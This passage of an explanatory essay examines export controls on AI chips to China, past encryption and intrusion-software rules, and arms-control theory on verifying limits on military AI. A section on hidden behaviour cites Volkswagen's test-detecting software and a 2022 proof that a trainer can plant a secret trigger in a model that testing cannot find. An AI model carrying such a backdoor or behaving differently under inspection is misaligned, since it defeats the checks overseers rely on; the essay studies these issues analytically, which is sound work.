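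In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had arrived in China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China itself had begun to restrict the imports. The first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August, but each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason.

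Congress may soon set stricter limits by law. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House's final defence bill included three export control measures. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

### How far have the controls held China back?

Huawei is far behind Nvidia in computing power. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a study by Somala and Bye (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, while Nvidia makes about 6 million. Huawei's newest chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300 and half that of the four-year-old H100. With fewer and weaker chips, Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about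 four years behind until 2030.

The controls on equipment explain much of this gap. A chip's performance depends on how many transistors fit on it, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the smallest ones. It is not allowed to sell them to China, and Somala and Bye think China is unlikely to have its own machines before 2030. Huawei plans to compensate by connecting as many as 8,192 chips in one system, much as buyers clustered ordinary computers in the 1990s, but unlike those buyers it has to accept slower links between distant chips.

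Satellite pictures also suggest that China has less AI computing power than the United States. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units on the roofs of one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They used the count to estimate how much electricity the site could use and how many chips it held, which they put at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. The largest American site, Colossus 2, has about 14 times as much computing power. The gap is also consistent with the database of supercomputers that put China's share of the world's AI computing at 15 per cent in 2025.

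Smuggling has narrowed the gap by an unknown amount. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they would provide more computing power than the Inner Mongolian site has. American investigators are also examining Megaspeed, a Singapore company that made deals for Nvidia chips reportedly worth $12 billion. Some of those chips may have gone to China, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Factories can also end up making chips for companies they are barred from supplying. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI chip and found a processor made by TSMC of Taiwan, which American rules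 barred from supplying Huawei.

The gap between the best American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in chips. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Chinese developers use their chips efficiently, learn from published research and rent computers abroad. American companies also accuse them of training on answers copied from American models. Without the controls, the gap might be even smaller. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

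How much chip controls affect an army depends on what it wants to do. Adapting an existing model may take 64 chips and a few hours, and border controls will not stop a shipment that small. When Georgetown University researchers searched Chinese military purchase records from 2020, they could identify 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies. Most drones need far less computing power than any of these controls cover. The controls do more to hinder work that needs tens of thousands of chips at once, such as training a leading model or running one for a whole armed force. They limit a country's total computing power, which affects its armed forces only if civilian users compete with them for it. A government that gave its army priority for every chip could protect it from most of the shortage.

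### Do the controls make China self-reliant?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that the controls were a failure because they gave his Chinese competitors a market. He had an obvious commercial interest, but the sales figures partly support him. Chinese chips now make up more than half of the Chinese market, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), a summary by the investment firm AdValorem of data from the market researcher IDC, puts Huawei's shipments in China at 572,000 in the first half of 2026, up 86 per cent in a year, and Nvidia's at 678,000, down 44 per cent. If Kessler was right, few of those Nvidia chips can have been H200s. Some analysts expect Chinese makers to supply 90 per cent of the market eventually (Tom's Hardware, *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's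 domestic market*).

Huawei's market share grows if Nvidia's sales shrink, even if Huawei makes no more chips than before, so a larger share does not mean that Chinese buyers have enough chips. China also wanted independence before the controls existed, and set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014. In 2022, American policy gave Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips they had previously avoided.

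The H200 sales were a rough test of Huang's argument that access to American chips keeps China dependent. Beijing held most of the chips at the border while Chinese companies were short of computing power, although Huang's argument implies that it should have taken as many as it could get. This suggests that relaxing the controls in 2026 came too late to stop China's drive for self-reliance. It doesn't show what would have happened if the United States had never imposed the controls.

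The two halves of the policy also work against each other. The ban on chips gives Chinese manufacturers guaranteed customers, whose money pays for better products, while the ban on chipmaking equipment limits what those manufacturers can make. By Epoch AI's figures, the equipment ban has had the stronger effect so far, and selling large numbers of H200s would offset part of that effect. Huawei's expected output for 2026 equals roughly 750,000 to 1.1 million H100s, if each Huawei chip counts as half to three-quarters of an H100. The 879,000 approved chips would about double that supply if all of them matched the H200.

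Refusing to sell China advanced chipmaking machines will achieve little once it can make its own, and by then the United States will have lost a customer it could have pressured in a crisis. Supporters of the controls reply that the next few years may matter more than the following ten, but that is true only if an early lead in AI lasts.

### Encryption and the printed book

Software is much easier to move across a border than a rack of chips. Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, as a munition. Companies could generally export mass-market programs only if the keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion keys. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days by trying keys on about 120 workstations.

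Stronger programs had already left the country. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in January 1996. The export rules covered a program on a disk but not in a printed book, so PGP's supporters published its source code as a book. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the pages of a new version and rebuilt the program legally.

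By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. The mathematics was public, so foreign programmers did not need an American copy. The US government dropped most of its limits on encryption exports in January 2000. The limits had probably delayed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products, which helped American eavesdroppers for some years, but a foreign army that wanted strong encryption could get it. The limits also left a weakness in web security. In 2015 researchers found that about a third of secure websites still accepted the weak keys designed to meet the old export rules, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them.

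### The intrusion software rule

In December 2013 the Wassenaar countries agreed to control exports of the systems that create, deliver and operate *intrusion software*, and of the technology for developing it. Intrusion software gets past a computer's defences to extract data or take over the machine. European companies had been selling it to governments that used it against dissidents. The negotiators left the software itself off the control list, because a victim who carried an infected laptop across a border would have become an exporter.

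Security companies objected to that last item when the Commerce Department proposed its version in May 2015. They said a researcher might need a licence to send a foreign colleague details of a newly found flaw. Defenders use much the same knowledge as attackers, and they often have only hours to share it. The department withdrew the proposal. In 2017 the Wassenaar countries exempted disclosing flaws and responding to attacks, and the American rule took effect in 2022.

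The control had some effect on companies, which have offices, invoices and customers. Italy revoked the general export licence of one maker, Hacking Team, in 2016. But Italian officials had granted that licence after the new rule took effect, so the rule could only be as strict as the government applying it. Between those two decisions, an intruder broke into Hacking Team and published its files online, including source code, and licensing officials had no way to recover them.

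### Two AI models withdrawn for 19 days

The United States first tried to control AI models directly in January 2025. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it exempted open-weight models. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally removed it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

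In June 2026 the US government used export controls on finished AI models, although an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. In October an analysis in the law journal Lawfare concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice.

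The order could work because Anthropic's ordinary customers send their questions to computers that hold Claude's weights and get back only the answers. The company can therefore cut everyone off at once and restore the service just as easily. The government could never have cut off users of PGP, or of the open-weight models that Chinese military researchers have adapted. But the order stopped an American company from offering its best products for 19 days, and it would not have affected a rival's army that relied on its own or downloaded models.

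Such an order affects only the copies the company controls. A spy who had stolen the weights and had enough chips to run them could have kept using the models throughout those 19 days.

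## Why is software harder to limit than missiles or warships?

A government can order its own companies to stop selling a chip or to switch off a model, but it can't order a rival to do so. To limit what a rival builds, it needs an agreement and a way to check that the rival is complying. A state can prove that it has no forbidden weapons by letting the other side inspect wherever it likes, but states seldom allow this, and most of them arm without any agreed limits.

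Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that arms control is rare because inspectors see more than the weapons they are checking for. Someone who searches a base for banned missiles also learns where the fuel is, which hangars are empty and how alert the guards are, all of which would help an attacker. A workable agreement needs enough transparency to expose cheating, but not so much that it endangers the inspected side. Coe and Vaynman's mathematical model of this *transparency–security trade-off* helps explain why it matters so much whether a weapon is visible.

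### When satellites and spies are enough

In the model, state A keeps watch and state B is tempted to arm in secret. In each period they divide something both want, such as territory or influence, with a total value of 1. A has no inspectors in B's territory. It relies on spies and on *national technical means*, its own satellites, sensors and intercepts. A deal is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

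The symbols have these meanings:

- **δ** (delta) is how much a benefit in the next period is worth compared with the same benefit now.
- **λ** (lambda) is the chance that one period of secret effort produces the weapon.
- **τ** (tau) is the chance that A detects an effort that has not yet succeeded.
- **k** is what one period of effort costs B.
- **W** is what B can expect from a conflict once it has the weapon, added up over the whole future.
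- **V** is what B gets if the deal collapses before it has the weapon.
- **S** is what the two sides together save by keeping the deal instead of falling back into an arms race or a war.

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, which equals the gain from having the weapon multiplied by the chance of getting it, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is what B risks losing, since A can use the savings from the deal to offer B better terms and can withdraw them when it learns that B has cheated. A learns this either because the new weapon appears, with probability λ, or because it detects an unsuccessful attempt, with probability τ(1 − λ).

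Some invented numbers show how the condition works. If δ is 0.9, a value of 1 in every period adds up to 10 over the whole future. Suppose that without a deal, A would get 5, B would get 4, and their arms race would waste the remaining 1. Then V is 4 and S is 1. Suppose also that the weapon would raise B's share to 8, and that each attempt has a one-in-five chance of success and costs 0.05.

- Temptation: −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.2 × (8 − 4) = 0.67
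- Expected loss from cheating: 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8τ) × 1 = 0.18 + 0.72τ

The deal holds only if τ is at least 0.49 ÷ 0.72, or about 0.68. Missile silos are large and take a long time to dig, so A might detect them with a probability of 0.9 in each period. B's expected loss would then be 0.83, more than the temptation to cheat. If A had only a 0.1 chance of detecting forbidden software, B's expected loss would be 0.25 and it would cheat. A state that kept trying until it had the weapon or got caught would succeed 22 per cent of the time with silos and 71 per cent of the time with software.

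The result is sensitive to speed. If attempts succeeded a quarter of the time instead of a fifth, A would need to detect 93 per cent of them, and even the silo deal would fail. How quickly commercial computing can be converted is therefore a problem for arms control as well as for military planners.

Coe and Vaynman also assume that A sometimes misses cheating but never mistakes innocent activity for cheating. That assumption is reasonable for silos. With software, A would find many innocent projects that looked suspicious, and would have to ignore some signs of real cheating or punish a state that had kept its word. The model therefore probably makes software look easier to limit than it is.

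### When a deal needs inspectors

If A can't see enough from outside, B can let inspectors in. This raises τ, but it may also improve A's chances in a war. A might then prefer to use what it has learned, and B, expecting this, might throw the inspectors out and start arming. Let X be what A could expect from a conflict fought with the inspectors' knowledge. A deal then has to meet a further condition:

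1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1 ÷ (1 − δ)

The left-hand side adds the value of the current period to what each state could get by openly breaking the deal. The right-hand side is the total available to share, which is 10 in the example. If the left-hand side is larger, no division can satisfy both states.

With the same numbers as before, X can't exceed about 5.26. A's prospects without inspections were 5, so a deal is possible only if inspections improve them by no more than about 5 per cent. If inspections raised A's prospects to 5.2 and cut B's from 4 to 3.8, a deal would be possible if inspectors could detect at least 73 per cent of attempts. If inspections raised A's prospects to 5.5, no deal would be possible, even if inspectors detected every attempt.

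Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing of military value, two states could always reach a deal, however tempting the weapon was. Mistrust alone would not prevent a deal, because the inspected state could let in enough inspectors to remove any doubt.

"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" tests the argument on three rivalries that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. One is the case of Iraq, which had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Iraq still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because its leaders believed the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies had little direct evidence of continuing programmes, but they attributed the lack of evidence to Iraq's skill at hiding things. The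 United States invaded in 2003.

Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to make sure that Germany stayed weaker. Britain resisted them because they might reveal its own weaknesses. The great powers did agree to limit battleships, which they could watch through ordinary espionage. Even then, a ship's tonnage was harder to check than the number of ships. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* put into Gibraltar for repairs, and the British found that it was well over the treaty's limit of 10,000 tons.

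### Which technologies are hardest to limit?

Nearly all military technologies have some civilian use, yet states have limited many of them. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) uses two properties to explain why some technologies are harder to limit than others.

*Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what a technology looks like, how people develop and make it, where and how they deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. A battleship has heavy armour and large guns that no cargo ship carries. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations looks much like one that enriches it for bombs. If outsiders can't tell the difference, they need inspections or much better intelligence.

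*Integration* is how widely a technology is used across a country's armed forces and economy. High integration makes each inspection more dangerous to the host country because the inspector may learn about other uses of the technology. An inspector at a drone factory, for example, may learn about many other weapons and products that use the same motors, batteries and radios, while an inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about the country's tanks.

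Vaynman and Volpe applied these ideas to 24 technologies since the Industrial Revolution. Some changed character over time, so they counted 29 episodes:

| Military use | Range of uses | Episodes | Examples | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Narrow | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites | Treaties with few problems over checking |
| Hard to distinguish | Narrow | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology, hypersonic vehicles | Nuclear and chemical treaties with intrusive inspections, nothing on hypersonic vehicles |
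| Easy to distinguish | Wide | 16 | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles | Many limits, which states checked through intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | Wide | 5 | Cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, satellites since 1970 | One treaty, with no verification system |

They call the combination in the last row the "dead zone", because states need intrusive inspections but find them too risky to accept. In the other three rows, states can usually find a way round the problem. For example, West Germany worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage. But it raised no wider military objection, and saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

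After the First World War, Germany had to accept inspectors in factories that could make either military or civilian goods. The victors told the inspectors to distinguish general machinery from machinery meant for arms, but many machines could do both jobs. The inspectors had to make repeated surprise visits, and according to a history that Vaynman and Volpe cite, the firm Rheinmetall still produced artillery under cover of railway work. Germany submitted to this because it had lost a war, and the United States and China are unlikely to accept anything similar for their data centres.

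### Missiles became easier to limit, satellites harder

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. American satellites had already found the main Soviet space launch sites. But Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch facilities, so the Americans asked to inspect both. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed.

Over the next few years, the two kinds of rocket became more different. The Soviet Union moved its missiles into hardened underground silos. Space rockets became larger, kept their liquid fuel and still launched from well-known sites with a lot of equipment around them. By 1971 American intelligence could easily tell the two apart. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the SALT I and SALT II agreements of the 1970s limited missiles without inspections.

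Space weapons became harder to limit over time. In 1966 an American study found that it would be "extremely difficult" for the Soviets to hide a programme to put bombs in orbit, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons there without any provision for checking compliance. During the 1970s, crewed spaceflight shifted towards space stations, and civilian craft had more reasons to approach and dock with other spacecraft. A craft that can get close enough to a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Armies and companies also began to depend on satellites for many more purposes.

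The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons, and failed each time. In the first round, the Soviets repeatedly asked to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. The Americans insisted it was a civilian vehicle but found no good way to prove it. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban and that inspections might create an "unacceptable risk" by revealing American secrets.

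Bad relations alone can't explain these failures, because the two governments signed SALT II in June 1979, while the satellite talks were getting nowhere, and agreed in 1987 to destroy whole classes of missile. The Reagan administration also wanted anti-satellite weapons, and in September 1985 an American fighter shot down an old satellite with a missile. A government that wants to keep a weapon has good reason to say that nobody could verify a ban on it, so the 1984 report is weaker evidence than Vaynman and Volpe suggest.

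Vaynman's two articles also explain SALT I differently. She and Coe credit the United States' growing ability to watch Soviet missiles from outside. She and Volpe argue that the missiles themselves became easier to recognise, and that better satellites had little to do with it. Either change would raise τ in the model, and both probably helped. The difference matters for software because better satellites help only if there is something to photograph.

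### The treaty that left out verification

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing or possessing biological weapons but has no system for checking compliance. The negotiators left one out because the Soviet Union would not have accepted inspections. The United States had already decided to give up its own biological weapons, which it thought had little military value, and assumed the Soviets had little reason to cheat.

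The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention on a huge scale. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin did not admit until 1992 that the weapons programme had continued. Negotiations to add a verification system to the convention failed in the early 2000s. By then, equipment with both civilian and military uses had spread around the world, and biotechnology companies opposed inspections that might expose their research.

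Like software, chemical plants have both civilian and military uses, and the chemical industry supplies much of the economy. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 provides for inspections. According to Vaynman and Volpe, chemical companies had fewer secrets to lose because their technology was older and governments already regulated them heavily. Officials eventually persuaded them to accept inspectors.

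This comparison also shows a weakness in the theory. Vaynman and Volpe rate both chemical technology and modern biotechnology as rare in military use, common in civilian use, and hard to distinguish between the two uses. But they put only biotechnology in the dead zone, after examining whether military or commercial concerns had mattered more in each debate. That comes close to sorting the cases by their outcomes. If chemical technology belonged in the dead zone too, two of its six cases would have produced treaties, one with serious inspections. The prospects for a treaty would still be poor, but not as poor as the term "dead zone" suggests.

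The biological treaty set a rule that almost every government says it accepts, and some states have abandoned their programmes. Vaynman and Volpe nevertheless raise the possibility that having no treaty would have been better than having one that the Soviet Union could break in secret. An unverified ban on military AI could similarly hold back the states that obeyed it and protect a state that secretly broke it.

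### Copies, updates and hidden behaviour

Several properties make software hard to limit, and the most basic is that copying it costs almost nothing. The New START treaty capped each side's deployed nuclear warheads at 1,550, according to Sandia National Laboratories. A state that hid one extra warhead would have gained very little. With software, one hidden copy is enough to equip every drone in an army, so a ceiling of 1,550 copies would be meaningless. Only a complete ban makes sense, and complete bans need the closest monitoring. Coe and Vaynman make this point about nuclear weapons, arguing that a secret bomb matters much more if the limit is zero than if it is a hundred.

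Inspectors can't reliably confirm that a state has destroyed its software. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had eliminated 2,692 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, while inspectors from the other side watched. But an inspector who watches an engineer delete a file can't tell how many copies remain elsewhere. The failure of the American encryption rules shows that a single copy outside official control is enough to defeat a limit.

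A state can change software after inspectors leave. Lamberth and Scharre point out that updating software is far quicker and easier than building another missile or enrichment plant. Suppose a treaty allowed drones that steer themselves to a target a person has chosen, but banned drones that choose their own. An inspector might find that every drone in a warehouse complied, and the owner could load different software that night. Constant monitoring would detect the change, but it would also flag harmless updates. Armies update their equipment before a war, when the other side is most likely to interpret an unexplained change as a violation.

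Drones with different software could look exactly the same. An observer can see a drone's camera, but not what its software does with the images. Lamberth and Scharre observe that a "smart" weapon may look much like a "dumb" one of the same type. Hiding an algorithm doesn't reduce a weapon's performance, whereas removing a warship's visible guns and armour to deceive an observer would make the ship less useful in battle.

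If the owner hands over the software, engineers can read ordinary program code line by line, though a large program takes a long time to understand and may depend on settings stored elsewhere. A trained model is harder to understand because its behaviour comes from billions of weights, none of which has a plain meaning on its own. Fujimoto and Benz judge that *mechanistic interpretability*, the effort to work out what the parts of a neural network do, is not yet mature enough to supply evidence that all experts would accept.

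Inspectors could test the software instead, but tests cover only the situations that someone thinks to try. Suppose a drone would attack without permission in one situation out of 100,000. If inspectors tried 10,000 situations at random, they would have less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing an attack. A dishonest owner can make detection much less likely. Volkswagen programmed about 11 million diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run cleanly until it was over. Regulators had tested such cars for years before American researchers measured the exhaust on the road and found that it was dirtier than in the tests. In 2022 the computer scientist Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved, under standard assumptions in cryptography, that whoever trains a model can give it a secret trigger that no practical amount of testing will find.

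Full access would be dangerous for the honest side too. An inspector can't take a missile home but could copy a model's weights, which would give the inspector's country the model. That country could then use it, or search for ways to fool it, as the air force in DARPA's 1983 example did with its enemy's radar. The access most likely to expose cheating would therefore also help an attacker most.

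### How inspectors told two missiles apart

The INF Treaty shows how physical evidence can help verify arms limits. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20. According to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, the SS-20 was mobile, easy to hide and armed with three warheads that could strike separate targets. The treaty did not cover the SS-25, which had one warhead and a range of 10,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union planned to station SS-25s at some of the old SS-20 bases. Both missiles travelled in sealed canisters, and the Americans feared that an SS-20 could be hidden in an SS-25 canister.

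An inspector with the right equipment could tell an SS-20 missile from an SS-25, so Fujimoto and Benz overstate the problem when they describe the two as externally identical. The official history of the American inspection agency, in the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, calls them "outwardly similar". Their first stages resembled each other, and so did the size and weight of their canisters. But the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and the SS-25's second stage was 20 centimetres longer.

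American inspectors could check what left the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk without learning how the Soviets built the missiles. Up to 30 of them lived beside the factory, which assembled the SS-25. They watched the gates day and night but had no right to go inside. They could weigh and measure any railway wagon big enough to carry a banned missile, and take an image of its contents. Eight times a year they could pick a missile and look into its open canister. Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a rocket motor plant in Utah.

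At missile bases, the inspectors measured neutrons, particles from a warhead's plutonium that pass through the wall of a canister. Three warheads produce a different pattern from one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the procedure. In the summer of 1989, an American team took reference measurements at one base with SS-20s and another with SS-25s, and its Soviet escorts confirmed them. During later inspections, both sides recorded the readings outside each canister. If a reading was within 50 per cent of the reference, the missile passed. If not, the Soviets had to open the canister. The Americans could also choose one canister at random and have it opened, whatever the readings.

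The neutron measurements worked because they showed whether a canister held one warhead or three without revealing how to build a warhead or how accurate the missile was. *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a paper from Sandia, notes that they were the treaty's only provision for checking nuclear components. The Soviets also couldn't change the result by sending the missile an update. Nobody has found a way to measure from outside whether a drone's software chooses its own targets without revealing anything else about it.

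Software is hard to verify because inspectors can see very little of what matters about it. Missiles pose the same problem to a lesser degree, since their silos are visible but their range is not. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty with a new cruise missile, the 9M729. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's canister near Moscow and said that the missile could fly only 480 kilometres. American officials replied that nobody could judge its range by looking at a tube, and the United States left the treaty that August.

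### Does the theory settle the matter for AI?

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI face "insurmountable challenges". They expect military systems to look like civilian ones, with any difference deep inside the software, and they expect AI to spread so widely that governments will refuse inspections. The first prediction is plausible, and the second has largely come true.

Their data can't establish the conclusion, though, because they don't include AI. The dataset covers only weapons and the platforms that carry them. It excludes components, technologies that improve other weapons, support equipment and means of production, and most military AI falls into one of those groups. The only software counted as a separate technology is software that breaks into computers or disrupts them. The conclusion about AI therefore extrapolates from five cases, including motor vehicles,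 which few governments have ever had much reason to limit by treaty.

In their appendix, Vaynman and Volpe rate some of the technologies they left out. They rate both semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and widely used, and no arms control treaty limits either. Vaynman and Volpe don't count these cases as further support for their theory, because states had little to gain from limiting these technologies in the first place, and counting them would exaggerate the effect of the technology. The same caution should apply to AI in general. If no treaty covers aircraft maintenance software, for example, the most likely reason is that no state wants one.

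"AI" is too broad a category for a single conclusion, so the theory is more useful for particular weapons that some governments do want to limit. A drone that chooses its own targets is hard to distinguish from one that doesn't, and it shares its parts with millions of other drones. A huge automated warship would be easier to find and count, whatever software it ran.

### The case for narrow bans

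Lamberth and Scharre agree that a ban on all military AI would be unworkable, and compare it to nineteenth-century governments agreeing on "no industrialization". But those governments did limit particular products of industry, such as exploding bullets and poison gas, with mixed results. Lamberth and Scharre think states could do the same with particular uses of AI, and they ask whether any proposed limit is both desirable and feasible.

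A limit is desirable if the weapon seems horrible or destabilising enough to outweigh its military value. How feasible it is depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can obey it, whether they can check on one another and how many of them must agree. The last century has examples of limits failing on nearly all of these points.

States could exploit the wording of a treaty on "AI weapons", since engineers don't agree on what counts as AI. Before the First World War, states banned poison gas in projectiles, but at Ypres in 1915 Germany released chlorine from canisters on the ground, which the wording technically allowed. An army whose software sometimes does unexpected things could also break a rule by accident. In 1940 Britain and Germany were still avoiding attacks on each other's cities when German bombers went off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin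 in reply, and the restraint soon collapsed.

The most encouraging precedent is the 1995 ban on lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It doesn't limit a laser's power, so armies can still use lasers to measure distance or guide bombs. There are no inspections, but Lamberth and Scharre consider the ban a success so far. The Coe–Vaynman model suggests why. If a weapon adds so little that δλ(W − V) is smaller than k, the temptation to cheat is negative and a deal holds even if nobody is watching. An army has cheaper ways to disable a soldier, and most people find deliberate blinding repugnant.

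Autonomous weapons are harder to limit because they are useful. In Ukraine, guidance software lets drones hit targets after jamming has cut the link to their pilots, and neither army would give that up. Lamberth and Scharre also note that banning a weapon can be easier before armed forces come to rely on it. They wrote that in 2023, before AI guidance became common in small drones. It is probably too late to ban drones that steer themselves to a target chosen by a person, but it may not be too late to ban drones that choose people to attack.

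Another approach is to limit what a machine does instead of what it contains. Vaynman and Volpe favour this for technologies in the dead zone, even though states could then respond to a violation only after the damage had occurred. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 worked this way, banning the use of chemical and biological weapons but not their manufacture. Lamberth and Scharre suggest rules for how uncrewed ships should behave near other vessels. Any navy could check compliance by watching the ships, without seeing their code. A software update could change a ship's behaviour before its next voyage, but other navies would at least see the result. A rule against letting AI launch nuclear weapons may be the most desirable limit of all, but a rival would have almost no way of observing whether a state obeyed it.

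States can also limit a visible feature that accompanies the one they care about. Several Cold War treaties banned or capped whole classes of missile, including those with conventional warheads, because nobody could easily tell from outside which ones were nuclear. Lamberth and Scharre apply this idea to swarms of small drones that hunt people. States could ban all small armed drones, with or without AI, so that inspectors would need to look only for explosives and motors, not algorithms. The drawback is that states would have to give up weapons they depend on. Ukraine, which budgeted for 9 million drones in 2026, would not sign such a ban while the war lasts.

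## Could limits on military AI be verified?

No verification system catches every violation. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) uses a more modest standard from the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, which is that monitors should detect any militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator the benefit. There is little time to do this with software, because a state can train a model within weeks and change a drone's program overnight.

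Monitors could watch the chips that train a model, inspect the part of a weapon that controls the use of force, measure the weapon from outside, or judge what it does. Each method suits a different kind of agreement.

### Watching the chips

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe how rival states could monitor work that keeps thousands of high-end chips busy for months. Each state would declare its large computing clusters and what they had done. The other side would then check four claims:

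- The declared work happened as described.
- That work obeyed the rules.
- The declared clusters did no other large job.
- The state has no undeclared clusters.

A cheat needs to defeat only one of these checks, so the scheme is as strong as the weakest of them. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six separate sources of evidence, which they call layers:

| Layer | What monitors observe | What it could give away | Readiness in 2025 |
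|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Signed records of the programs and data each chip used | Models and code, if someone breaks the protection | Partly exists, probably too weak against a hostile state |
| Taps on the network between chips | Samples of the data that chips exchange | Models and code, if the tap leaks | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors outside chips | Power use, temperature, electromagnetic signals | The pace and scale of the work | Technical problems unsolved |
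| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | What staff know, within an agreed scope | Close to ready, effectiveness unknown |
| Interviews | Answers from staff, and contradictions between them | What staff let slip | Close to ready, effectiveness unknown |
| National intelligence | Communications, computer networks, human sources | Little beyond what spies already collect | In use |

Power meters can show how much computing the chips did, but not what it was for, so monitors would combine them with another check. Suppose a company declares that a cluster spent March training a translation model. It sends the model, data and code to a *trusted cluster*, a small data centre that both states guard. The monitoring state supplies the computers, and the inspected state controls what leaves the building, letting out only the final verdict. The trusted cluster repeats randomly chosen parts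 of the training to see whether the results match. Monitors then compare the computing that the declared training required with the total that the power readings imply.

The comparison always has a margin of error. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) describes a similar accounting system for companies that agree to slow down. Dean and Larsen, who designed it, think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies tried to cheat. With an error of that size, a company with a million chips as fast as Nvidia's H100 could still hide the work of 60,000, enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 48 days.

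Records made by the chips themselves would be more precise. In a pilot project with Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute has already used chip security features to test AI confidentially. But Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of these features in 2024. Hardware flaws often can't be repaired, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

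Inspectors can question AI developers more easily than they can examine chips. Large projects are also hard to keep secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its first Gemini models, so a secret project of that size would be at risk of leaks. A state could use a smaller, carefully vetted team, which would get more done if AI did more of the research.

#### Finding hidden clusters

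*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, while there are tens of thousands of data centres, and satellite images rarely show which of them do AI work. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras within a year if governments let them in. The millions of chips already sold would be much harder to find, as the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China suggests.

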